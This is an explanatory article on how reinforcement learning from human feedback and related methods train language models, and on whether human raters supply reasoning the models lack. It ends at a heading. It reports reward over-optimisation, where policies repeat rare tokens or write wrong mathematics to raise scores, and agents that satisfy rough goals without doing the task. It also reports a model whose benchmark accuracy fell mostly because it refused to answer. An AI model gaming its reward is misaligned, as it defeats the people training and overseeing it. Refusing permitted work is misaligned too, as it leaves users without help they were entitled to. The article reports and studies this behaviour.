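# Reinforcement learning from human feedback in language models, and whether it makes up for missing reasoning ability

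## How language models are trained on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of which answers are better. People compare answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their choices by scoring answers, and the developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. OpenAI used the method for ChatGPT in 2022, and Anthropic, Meta, NVIDIA and others have since used it for their own models. It made chatbots much easier to use. People still disagree about whether it made them better at reasoning, and some critics argue that human judgement substitutes for an ability the models lack. Much of that argument depends on what people contribute and at which step.

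### From a base model to a model that answers

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one and repeats the step until an answer is complete. Developers first create a base model by training it only to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web.

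A base model treats a prompt as text to continue. One example prompt in Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) is "Explain the concept of opportunity cost in economics". On the web, such a line often appears in a list of exam questions, so a likely continuation is another exam question. Lambert illustrates the problem with "What is the capital of France?", which a base model may follow with the same question about Germany and then Italy. Sometimes a base model does give the answer. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, completed a sentence about the US president in 2006 with George W. Bush, but then continued with executive orders, an internet gambling law and the numbering of calendar years. It had learned the fact but had not learned to give it and then stop.

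Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model that habit. The developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the base model to imitate the answers. Contractors wrote most of these answers in 2022, but other models write most of them today, and a typical set has around a million. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but only the answer's tokens count towards the loss, the number that training is designed to lower. After this stage, the model responds to the opportunity-cost prompt by explaining opportunity cost.

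A weakness of imitation is that each example shows one acceptable answer without showing how bad the alternatives are. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that the imitation objective does not distinguish serious errors, such as an invented fact, from trivial ones, such as a poorly chosen synonym.

### One comparison becomes a score

The fine-tuned model then answers the prompt twice. Software picks each token partly by chance, so the answers differ. Suppose answer A defines opportunity cost as the value of the best alternative a person gives up, and adds that an hour of study costs an hour's wages. Answer B reads just as smoothly but defines it as the total value of all the alternatives, a common mistake. A rater reads both and picks A.

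The dataset entry contains the prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice, but not the reason for the choice. The entry would be the same whether the rater chose A because they caught the mistake in B or because they liked the example in A. The choice also doesn't show that A is correct. Lambert notes that in some comparisons every answer is wrong, and the rater can only pick the better one.

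The next stage will need scores for far more answers than raters could read, so the developer trains a reward model to predict what they would choose. It usually starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model, with a new final layer that outputs a single number, r, for a prompt and an answer. To connect these numbers with choices, developers use a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952:

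P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.4 and answer B a score of 0.4, the gap is 1, and the predicted chance that a rater would pick A is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Because the prediction depends only on the gap, adding 10 to both scores would not change it, and a score of 1.4 on its own is no evidence that an answer is good. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points likewise represents the chance that one player beats the other.

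Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average of −log P(chosen answer preferred) over all the comparisons. With the scores above, our pair contributes 0.31. If the two scores were swapped, it would contribute 1.31, and training would change the model's parameters more. The formula simplifies how people judge answers, because it gives each answer one hidden strength and treats all disagreement as noise around it. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because people make mistakes even when the better option is obvious.

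### Raising the score without wrecking the model

The model being trained is now called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers for any prompt. When it gets the opportunity-cost prompt again, it writes a new answer, the reward model scores it, and the learning algorithm compares that score with an average one. The chapter *Reinforcement Learning* in Lambert's book describes the update as a product of two parts: the direction in which to move the parameters to make this answer more probable, and a number for how good the answer was. The answer becomes more likely if the number is positive and less likely if it is negative. After thousands of batches, answers like A should be common and answers like B rare, provided the reward model has learned the actual difference between them and not something that merely went along with it, such as the presence of an example.

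No rater takes part in this stage. Human judgement reaches the policy only through the reward model.

Developers do not simply maximise the score, either. They maximise the expected score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(y|x) ‖ π_ref(y|x))

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer that the policy π produces for it, E is the average over prompts and answers, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. The developer chooses β, which sets how heavily that divergence is penalized.

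If β is 0.1 and the policy has become ten times as likely as the starting model to write answer A, A's reward drops by 0.1 × ln 10 ≈ 0.23, from 1.4 to 1.17. A thousandfold increase would lower the reward by 0.69, still less than the gap of 1 between A and B. So at this setting, the penalty lets the policy move far from the starting model as long as the reward model's scores differ clearly.

Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from its starting model. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and it keeps the answers close to the kind the reward model was trained on. The reward model estimates what raters would choose, but it is fitted to a limited set of texts. Far from those texts, it can give high scores to bad answers, and reinforcement learning is very good at finding them. Lambert describes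 policies that repeat rare tokens because these happen to raise the score, and others that switch languages or write readable mathematics with wildly wrong answers. This is usually called over-optimisation.

### Training without a reward model, or without a rater

Running a policy, a reward model and a frozen copy together takes a lot of computation and is fiddly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, a method that uses neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. The penalised objective has an exact solution, in which an answer's probability is its starting probability times a factor that grows with its reward. Rearranging that solution shows that the reward implied by a policy is β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the gap between two rewards, so the shared term cancels,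 and the developer can replace the reward scores with this expression and train the policy directly on the comparisons. If training has doubled the probability of answer A and halved that of B, with β at 0.1, the implied gap is 0.14 and the predicted preference for A is only about 53%, so training continues to widen the gap. The penalty still acts implicitly, through the starting model in the formula, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains. *Direct Preference Optimization* reported results similar to or better than those of existing RLHF methods, with almost no tuning. In its basic form, however, DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs and never generates new answers during training, and according to Lambert, reinforcement learning still tends to give better results, despite the extra trouble.

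Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model in RLHF with a program that checks answers. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, kept the RLHF objective but gave a fixed reward for a correct answer and 0 for any other. *DéjàQ* (2026) writes the objective with a reward of 0 or 1 and the same β-weighted penalty. In one of Lambert's examples, the prompt asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The model writes out its working and puts the result in a box, and the program compares the boxed number with 77. For code, the program runs the model's function on inputs with known outputs. These checks test only the result, not how the model reached it. Because these rewards are harder to over-optimise, many developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty. But no simple program can decide whether an explanation of opportunity cost is clear, so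 our example prompt still needs human raters. RLVR also needs problems of the right difficulty. If the model always or never solves a problem, all its sampled answers earn the same reward, which gives the update no basis for favouring one answer over another. Many teams therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

### From simulated robots to InstructGPT

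The modern form of the method began with Atari games and simulated robots rather than language. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement that is easy to recognise but very hard to specify as a formula.

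Stiennon and colleagues applied the same loop to summaries of Reddit posts. In an attempt at summaries the year before, raters had liked output that the researchers thought was fairly poor. This time the team trained its raters closely, answered their questions in a chat room and checked their choices against its own. It collected 64,832 comparisons. Raters preferred a feedback-trained model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time. That model had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Summaries from a model ten times as large, with supervised fine-tuning only, were preferred 43% of the time. The feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries, which explained about a third of the gap among models of 6.7 billion parameters.

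Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, then extended the procedure from one task to nearly everything OpenAI's customers asked for. They started from GPT-3 and named the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's answers. Supervised fine-tuning used about 13,000 prompts with example answers, the reward model used 33,000 prompts with ranked answers, and reinforcement learning used 31,000 prompts without human labels. The contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, which is an efficient way to collect comparisons because a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs.

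The raters who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had produced none of it, agreed among themselves 77.3% of the time. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of raters outside their training group with 69.6% accuracy, almost as well as a fellow rater would have. The first group's agreement rate means that more than a quarter of its individual judgements would have gone the other way with a different rater.

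In the best-known result, raters preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. That figure fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples, so part of the original gap came from GPT-3 not treating the prompt as a request.

The comparison showed that the small model gave people more of what they had asked for, but it did not test whether that model could solve harder problems than the large one. The test prompts came from customers. In Ouyang and colleagues' breakdown, about 46% of customer prompts asked for a piece of writing and 11% for brainstorming, with no category for mathematics or logic. Ouyang and colleagues also reported that InstructGPT still made simple mistakes, such as accepting a false premise in a question, and that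 they had to mix ordinary web text into the last stage of training to limit losses on standard benchmarks.

### Where preference training sits in 2026

The three-step recipe is now one part of a much larger training process. Tulu 3, an open model family from late 2024, was trained on about a million example answers, then about a million preference comparisons, then with RLVR on roughly 10,000 prompts. Training for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, centred on reinforcement learning on checkable problems. It used reward models for general preferences only in the last of four stages, alongside more checkable problems, to improve the model for everyday use.

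In 2026 several developers, though not all, changed their training process again. They train a set of specialist models, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and then train one final model to match the specialists on text that the final model generates. Lambert counts nine specialists used to train Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4.

The amount of reinforcement learning used in training has grown greatly. In the December lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) compares the chip time used for reinforcement learning with that used for pre-training, the first long stage on web text. The ratio was about 5% for DeepSeek R1 and more than 170% for Beam, a model from October 2026. Much of this reinforcement learning is practice on long tasks with tools, in around a million simulated environments, and has little to do with raters comparing two answers.

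Base models have also changed. Between pre-training and reinforcement learning, developers now add a training stage that uses the best web text and worked-out chains of reasoning. Lambert says it is unclear whether a "true base model", trained on hardly any such reasoning, still exists. This makes it harder to measure what later training adds. In 2022, comparing a base model with its finished version covered all the training in how to answer, but in 2026 the base model may already have had some of the reasoning practice.

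Preference training is still part of how language models are trained. Lambert credits it mostly with improving style and capturing subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, and with a smaller gain in capabilities. Language models now often do the judging instead of people. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk at Cornell in November, Lambert (2026) reports that reinforcement learning now relies heavily on language models as graders where a program cannot check the answer. He writes in his book that it is unknown how much of the preference data behind the newest models comes from people and how much from other models.

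## The claim that human raters supply the reasoning models lack

John P. Nelson, who studies the ethics of AI at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made a broad version of the claim in 2023. His Scientific American essay, *ChatGPT and Other Language AIs Are Nothing without Humans*, argues that ChatGPT cannot compare or evaluate arguments by itself. ChatGPT can only imitate what people write when they evaluate something, and it favours text that resembles answers people have rated well. Nelson imagines a model trained on seven sentences about bears, three of which say that bears are secretly robots. The model would repeat that claim more readily than any other because it appears most often, and people would have to teach it otherwise. On this view, a good answer draws on the work of everyone who has told the model what a good answer is. Nelson adds that language models can't reliably generate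 new knowledge.

Robert J. Marks, an engineer at Baylor University, made a narrower claim two years later in Mind Matters' *Verify, Then Trust*. He accepts that language models are improving, but credits the improvement to programmers who put "Band-Aids" on their faults. His evidence is a list of past mistakes. One involves the prompt "John's mother had three children. Their names were Snap, Crackle and…?" Older models answered "Pop", after the cereal mascots. Newer ones answer "John", and Marks concludes that programmers clearly patched the error.

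Gary Smith, an economist at Pomona College, has collected chatbot failures since 2022. In *Let's Take the "I" Out of AI* (Mind Matters, 2023), he reported that ChatGPT said Russia had sent about 49 bears into space. He credited ChatGPT's growing accuracy to people continually monitoring and fine-tuning it. In *No, Large Reasoning Models Do Not Reason* (Mind Matters, 2025), he wrote that post-training, meaning everything done to a model after its base training, steers it towards better answers on prompts already known to cause trouble. He expects the failures to continue because nobody can anticipate every question.

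### Four things the claim can mean

If human feedback did play a part in the change from "Pop" to "John", someone may have noticed the mistake and added the right answer to that exact question to the training data. Marks describes this kind of item-by-item fixing.

Or perhaps no one at the company had ever seen the question, but raters had compared thousands of other answers and tended to choose the ones that fitted the facts in the prompt. The reward model learned that tendency, and the policy acquired it through training on the reward model's scores. In this case the model is using the raters' judgement, which is closest to Nelson's view.

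A third possibility is that the model already answered "John" in some attempts, and feedback made it do so more often. Feedback would then be eliciting an ability the model had from its earlier training. Finally, feedback may have improved only the appearance of reasoning. The model would set out its steps neatly and sound careful, but would be no more likely to reach "John" than before.

A developer may combine some or all of these four approaches. But item-by-item fixing can be distinguished from the others because the model should succeed on the question that people saw and fail on others much like it.

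### Testing for reasoning, and for understanding

A workable definition of reasoning ability is being able to reliably solve new problems that take several dependent steps, including when the wording or details change. The definition requires reliability because a single correct answer could be luck, and new problems because answers to familiar ones could be recalled. Changing the details of a familiar problem is an easy way to make a new one.

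Smith's deeper objection is that language models do not know what words mean or how they relate to the world. Performance can't settle whether he is right. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) cites an old point by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, that a correct output shows a system can produce the answer but reveals little about the process behind it. A model could pass every altered problem through a process that Smith still wouldn't call understanding. Failure wouldn't settle the question either. In the same study, adults solved only about half of a set of ordinary riddles, and nobody concludes from this that they don't know what the words mean. Smith himself wrote in 2023 that the most relevant question is whether computers are competent enough to be trusted with specific tasks, which can be tested.

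### From a corrected answer to a human correction

The argument for item-by-item fixing runs as follows:

1. A model got a question wrong.
2. People saw the failure, often because a critic had published it.
3. The model, or its successor, now gets the question right.
4. Therefore, people supplied the right answer.

The first three statements can all be true without the fourth. The new version may have a stronger base model. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reports that GPT-4 solved 15 problems that the psychologist Gary Marcus had used to expose failures of GPT-3. The answer may also have leaked. Critics usually publish the right answer along with the question, and the next base model may train on that page, or a chatbot may find it by searching the web. The improvement may also come from more general training. Andrew Gelman (2026), in *Retroactively Validated Hype*, suggests that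 engineers who see a published failure try to build something more general than a patch for that one question. And sometimes the model hasn't changed, because software picks tokens partly by chance and the same model can get a question wrong on one try and right on the next.

Smith ran into this last problem in March 2022. In January, he had asked GPT-3 four times whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with his eyes closed. The answers contradicted one another, and one included a question about whether he had a TV. In March, he got a sensible "no" both times he asked. He then made up new questions, such as whether it is easier to catch a banana or an angry cat, and got bad or evasive answers to seven of them. The next day, the answers to all seven were sensible. Smith concluded in Mind Matters' *The AI Illusion* that OpenAI's labellers were cleaning up the answers by hand.

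Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, repeated the story on his blog and later corrected it. His post, *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), now includes an OpenAI spokesperson's denial that the company hires people to edit generated answers, along with Smith's statement that he had been mistaken. OpenAI had made InstructGPT its default model in late January, so Smith's January and March answers probably came from different models, the later one with general training on human feedback.

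The overnight change is harder to explain. A blog reader repeatedly asked one of Smith's questions, whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat, and got both "A match" and the answer that either would do. If a model gives a sensible answer 80% of the time, it will give seven in a row about 21% of the time. At 50%, the figure is under 1%. So chance explains the change well only if Smith had picked seven unusual failures from a larger set of questions. Gelman also left open the possibility of an unannounced update.

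Smith later avoided the same mistake by repeating the original question. In Mind Matters' *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Inherently Frail and Unreliable* (2026), he describes asking Google's Gemini 3 to draw a possum with five body parts labelled, a task GPT-5 had done badly. Gemini's labels were correct two days in a row, and he suspected that Google's trainers had seen his example. When he asked for six labels, or for a kangaroo or a rabbit, the labels were badly wrong, which seemed to confirm his suspicion. But when he repeated the original request, Gemini failed that too, and he changed his mind about what the experiment showed.

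### What altered questions can separate

The better test is to ask the original question and several altered versions, many times each. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Original question | Altered versions |
|---|---|---|
| People supplied this particular answer | Right | Mostly wrong |
| The answer leaked onto the web | Right | Mostly wrong |
| Stronger base model or general training | Right | Mostly right |
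| Chance | Sometimes right | Sometimes right |

One could vary Marks's example by asking about Maria's mother, whose three children are Huey, Dewey and someone else. A model that has only stored "John" for the cereal question should wrongly answer "Louie". One could also write that John's *neighbour* had three children called Snap, Crackle and someone else. Here "Pop" is a reasonable guess, and a model that still answers "John" has learned the wrong lesson. Marks reports no results on versions like these, so his example doesn't show how the model came to answer correctly.

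Another of his examples counts slightly against him. In 2024, he asked ChatGPT for a picture of a woman with no teeth driving a Ferrari, with no elephants, and got a woman with teeth and four elephants. In 2025, the same prompt produced no elephants, but the woman still had teeth. Someone correcting the response to that prompt would presumably have fixed both errors, so the partial improvement looks more like the result of a new model that handles "no" somewhat better.

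The table shows an important limit of the test. A model that solves the original and fails the altered versions has probably stored an answer, but the result does not show whether the answer came from a rater or a web page. Smith met this problem in 2023 with the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a game-show host opens a losing door and offers the player a chance to switch. ChatGPT solved the usual version with three doors. With ten doors, it gave three different wrong answers, one of which advised against switching, although switching is still the better choice. Smith wrote that ChatGPT had recognised the original "either through textual training or human fine-tuning", and the evidence does not show which.

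In January 2025, Smith told four chatbots about a new version of tic-tac-toe in which the grid turns 90 degrees before play begins (Mind Matters, 2025). An empty grid looks the same after the turn, so the game is unchanged, but none of the four recognized this. That June, DeepSeek-R1 recommended turning the board clockwise for accessibility and counterclockwise for a challenge. In August, GPT-5 stated that the rotated game is identical to the ordinary one, according to the transcript in Mind Matters' *ChatGPT-5 Tries Out “Rotated” Tic-Tac-Toe*. But when Smith then asked which rotation would confuse people most, it ranked them, with 90 degrees to the right as the worst.

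By January 2026, a reader of Gelman's blog had received an answer from Gemini 3 Pro that explained the symmetry correctly. Another reader tried a related puzzle about chess, in which the knights and bishops swap both places and moves. Gemini 3's fast version failed it, and the version that reasons at length found the mistake when asked to try again. The same reader pointed out that both puzzles were already on the internet. These are single conversations and can't rule out leakage. But if a person had supplied the right answer, GPT-5 probably wouldn't have given a half-right one, since the foolish ranking was exactly what Smith had been publicising.

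### Marks's account of mathematics

Marks explains mathematical ability differently. Early models could not reliably multiply 5,623 by 9,622, but current ones can solve differential equations. He writes that programmers built their own mathematics software and that a "mixture of experts" directs each question to the right program.

In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many parallel blocks of parameters, called experts. For each token, a small router in the layer picks a few experts to use. The router and the experts are trained together, and successive words of a single answer can pass through different experts. None of the experts is a hand-written calculator. Developers use this design to save computation, because only a fraction of the model's parameters are used for any one token.

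Many chatbots can also use outside software, such as a calculator or a program that runs Python code, and Marks may have had this in mind. The model requests a calculation by writing it out as text, and the software returns the result. The software does some of the work, but the model still has to decide what to calculate. A rater doesn't supply the answer in either case.

### How 2026 models do on altered problems

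Fascendini and colleagues took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which is simply three days after Friday. Nine models answered every item ten times, averaging 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions. A hundred adults did better on the altered versions, scoring 80.5% compared with 50.5% on the originals.

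The drop varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 99% to 30%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 98% to 91%. To check for memorisation, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model could reproduce a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. We would expect this if models were recalling stored answers, but those answers appear to come mainly from web text, since a model that can recite a riddle must have seen it written down. A model can also remember the original and still solve the altered version. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly, yet Gemini solved nearly all the altered versions.

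None of the nine models had its extended reasoning mode switched on, and they were prompted for a one-sentence explanation, so they had little room to reason. More room usually helps. *PHANTOM RECALL (2025)* tested 11 models on 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles and found that prompting for structured thinking raised scores on the variants but did not close the gap with the originals. Sometimes extra reasoning makes answers worse. In an example from *Reasoning Model is Stubborn (2025)*, a puzzle about breeding rabbits specifies that the first pair is permanently infertile. A model without a reasoning mode correctly answered that the population would stay the same. The reasoning model dismissed this as too trivial, treated the infertility as temporary and produced the familiar Fibonacci sequence.

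Low scores on such tests also depend on how people choose the questions. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) told the people writing its altered puzzles to check that large models still failed each one, and to try again if the models succeeded. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, used software to rewrite questions until a strong model got them wrong. The title refers to a question that became popular in early 2026, about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models advised walking, which leaves the car at home. On 1,145 questions of this kind, the best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8%, and GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%. Wu and colleagues note that they built the test to expose weaknesses, so these figures don't estimate how often models fail in everyday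 use.

Some altered puzzles have no solution. In 2025, Smith relied on an Apple study in which reasoning models failed on harder versions of well-known puzzles, including one about ferrying pairs of people across a river. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking (2025)* points out that the river puzzle is impossible for more than five pairs when the boat holds three, and Apple had included such cases. This invalidates the scores on those cases, but not the study's results on other puzzles, such as the Tower of Hanoi.

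The car-wash question also shows that a model can go from failure to success without further training. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, put the question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in sets of 20 trials. With no other instructions, the model was wrong every time. When the prompt told it to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering, it was right 85% of the time. A person had supplied that procedure but not the answer.

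Some of the same models are much steadier on harder material with full reasoning switched on. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) took problems from the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, and disguised them in 13 ways, such as reversing the letters of each word or writing the text back and forth through a grid. In most cases they told the model how to decode the text. Average accuracy fell by only 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6, mostly because the model refused to answer, and by around 50% for some smaller models with downloadable weights. If people had merely corrected its answers to familiar wordings, GPT-5.4 should have done far worse. But the disguises don't change the answers, and the 2024 and 2025 AIME answers are public, so a model could also score well by decoding the text and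 remembering the solution.

### Problems whose answers nobody had

When a model solves an open research problem, the solution can't have come from a rater or a web page, because nobody had found it before. AI solved several such problems in the autumn of 2026.

One well-documented case is the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which was open for many years and concerns how much quantum computers can gain over ordinary ones. Under the theorem, for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot get by with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary one. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, November 2026) reports that the startup Physical Superintelligence found the proof on the third day of a run, using a research system built on an unreleased Anthropic model. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people the conjecture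 is named after, writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that Lean, a program that checks every logical step, has certified the proof, and that human experts have gone through it and understood it.

In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that multiplies n-digit whole numbers in very slightly fewer than n log n steps, as Aaronson (October 2026) describes in *The Mathocalypse*. The mathematician David Harvey (October 2026) wrote in a note on the algorithm that experts had widely believed n log n to be the best possible. In September, a well-informed rater shown two answers about whether anyone could beat that bound would probably have preferred the one that said no.

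Item-by-item fixing can't explain these results. They show that systems built on language models can sometimes generate new knowledge, but Nelson claimed that the models can't do so reliably. A few successes don't refute that, and one successful three-day run doesn't show how often such runs fail. The results are much weaker evidence about where the ability came from. The models had also learned from enormous amounts of mathematical text, and developers now put much of their reinforcement learning into tasks that programs can check, so the proofs don't single out preference training as the source.

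### What people do contribute

Nelson is right that language models depend on an enormous amount of human work. People wrote most of the text that base models learn from, and people decide what counts as a good answer. He cites a *Time* investigation that found hundreds of Kenyan workers had spent thousands of hours reading and labelling violent and abusive text for ChatGPT. But that work taught the model what to avoid saying, so it is weak evidence that people supplied the model's reasoning.

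Smith is right that developers work on known failures. A reader of *Retroactively Validated Hype* lists three ways to do it: more supervised fine-tuning, more RLHF, or hidden instructions in the prompt. The first two change parameters the model uses for every prompt, so correcting one answer also changes others, sometimes for the worse. The reader compares this to pressing a bumpy sheet of metal flat. Because the parameters are shared, fixing an answer is harder to distinguish from training a general ability. A hundred examples about trick questions may teach a model only those hundred answers or a general habit of checking what a question says before answering.

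Correcting individual answers also probably doesn't explain most of what a model like InstructGPT does, because customers sent it requests that none of its contractors had seen. If the contractors' judgement improved the answers to those requests, it was because the model generalised from the prompts they had worked on.

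## Why developers use human judgement for tasks models do poorly

Developers pay raters because, for many tasks, no program can tell a good answer from a bad one. People often can, and they do it more reliably than they can write an ideal answer or state the rule that makes an answer good. The model already produces better answers some of the time, so if people pick those out, training can make such answers more common. Raters don't have to do the task themselves. But this argument works only for tasks where all of these claims are true, and each of them is false for some tasks.

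### Tasks that no program can check

Christiano and colleagues gave the example of a robot meant to scramble an egg. Someone would have to define a well-scrambled egg in terms of the robot's sensor readings. If the definition is rough, the robot often learns to satisfy it without making an egg anyone wants.

Summaries have the same problem. Researchers often score them with ROUGE, a program that measures how much wording a summary shares with one a person wrote. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed with their raters about which of two summaries was better about 57% of the time when both came from models trained by imitation. Agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance, when both came from a model trained on human feedback. Selecting summaries by ROUGE score also stopped improving quality sooner, and at a much lower level, than selecting them with a reward model.

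Human raters usually add less when there is already a good way to check the result. Christiano and colleagues trained agents (programs that choose actions) to play seven Atari games without access to the score. On most of the games, comparisons made by contractors worked about as well as, or slightly worse than, comparisons that a program generated from the score.

Developers use human judgement for tasks models do poorly partly because many of those tasks have no automatic check. The journalist Josh Dzieza (2026) writes in *You Could Be Next*, a report for The Verge and New York Magazine, that models became competent at software engineering because they could run code, see whether it worked and try again. Financial analysis and advertising copy have no such test. Models can improve without raters at tasks that have one, so the tasks left for raters tend to be those models still do poorly.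 Critics are right that human work tends to be concentrated where models are weak, but the lack of automatic checks could produce this pattern even if raters supplied no reasoning.

### Recognising what one cannot produce

The backflip that Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot called Hopper is about the clearest case. Hopper is little more than a single jointed leg, so anyone can recognise its backflip even though nobody could demonstrate one with a body like that. For this task, the researchers themselves compared pairs of short clips while Hopper practised, and the reward model kept learning from their latest choices. After 900 comparisons, Hopper could repeatedly backflip and land upright. A different robot learned to run on one leg after 800 comparisons.

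People had to keep judging the agent's behaviour while it trained. In one test, Christiano and colleagues used only comparisons from the start of training, before the agent had learned much. On the table-tennis game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. They asked for comparisons because they found that people's comparisons were much more consistent than their numerical scores.

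Stiennon and colleagues applied the idea to writing. Reddit users often add a short summary to a long post, and the team kept about 123,000 posts whose summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long. They first trained models to imitate these summaries. Raters then compared pairs of summaries of the same post, written by various models or by Reddit users, and the team used these comparisons for RLHF.

In the final test, raters compared each model's summary with the Reddit user's own. The small feedback-trained model did better than an imitation-trained model ten times its size. Raters preferred the summaries of a larger feedback-trained model, with 6.7 billion parameters, to the users' own about 65% of the time, even after a correction for length. They gave 45% of this model's summaries 7 out of 7, compared with 23% of the Reddit users' summaries and 20% of those from an imitation-trained model of the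 same size. The larger feedback-trained model also summarised news articles almost as well as a model trained on news summaries, although it had been trained to summarise only Reddit posts.

So comparisons can take a model beyond the examples it first imitated. The study by Stiennon and colleagues doesn't show that raters judge summaries better than they write them, because Reddit users wrote the examples, without the detailed instructions and regular feedback that the raters had. A fairer test would have been to train the imitation model on an equal amount of carefully written summaries. Stiennon and colleagues say this was too expensive, as the comparisons alone had taken thousands of hours. People also often disagreed about which summary was better. Raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

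*Llama 2* (2023), the paper on Meta's chat model, makes the stronger claim that people can choose well between two answers they couldn't have written, much as people who can't paint can still judge a painting. Many of the researchers had at first preferred to train on example answers, since each one carries more information than a choice between two. They changed their minds because even skilled annotators write unevenly, and a model that imitates them learns their poor answers along with their good ones. Its performance is also limited by what the best of them can write. The researchers thought the same annotators were more consistent when comparing answers, but this was a reflection on their work and not a measurement.

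### The generation–verification gap

The generation–verification gap is the difference in difficulty between producing a solution and checking it. Filling in a sudoku might take an hour, but checking a completed one takes a minute or two. Most computer scientists believe that P does not equal NP, which means that for some problems a computer can quickly check a proposed solution but has no quick way to find one.

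Even if people find it easier to judge a summary than to write one, a model may not need fewer examples to learn judging than to learn writing. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) investigated this for models, starting from a puzzle about RLHF. A reward model learns about human judgement only from the comparisons, and the answers that the policy writes during reinforcement learning contain no new human judgement, so in theory training a reward model first can lose information but can't add any. The paper proved that RLHF and DPO lead to the same policy under ideal conditions, one of which is that the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same set of reward functions, but in practice reinforcement learning usually does better.

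To find out why, they used the DPO algorithm to train models to summarise Reddit posts, with and without practice. Without practice, the model learned directly from human comparisons. With practice, it wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the same comparisons ranked them, and the summarising model learned from the best and worst. Practice raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, by 10 to 12 percentage points.

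One explanation is that a rule for judging summaries is simpler than a procedure for writing them. Comparisons between summaries may be enough to learn the rule but not to learn the procedure directly. Once a reward model has learned the rule, reinforcement learning only has to search among policies that do well by some simple rule, rather than all possible policies. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the policy selected good summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy.

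If this is right, practice should stop helping when judging is as complicated as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this with two-word summaries, and practice raised the win rate by about one point at most. They also tested it using a version of ROUGE as the measure of quality, and practice didn't help at all. To predict a ROUGE score, a reward model would need the information in the reference summary for each post, and a model with that information could write the summary itself.

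This evidence comes from one task and one family of models, and Swamy and colleagues say only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the alternatives. Both versions of the model learned from human preferences, so the experiment measures the value of practising against a learned judge and doesn't compare reinforcement learning with imitating example answers. It matters for the critics' argument that the practising model improved without any additional human judgement, by using its own search to find summaries that met a standard people had already supplied.

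### When judging is as hard as doing

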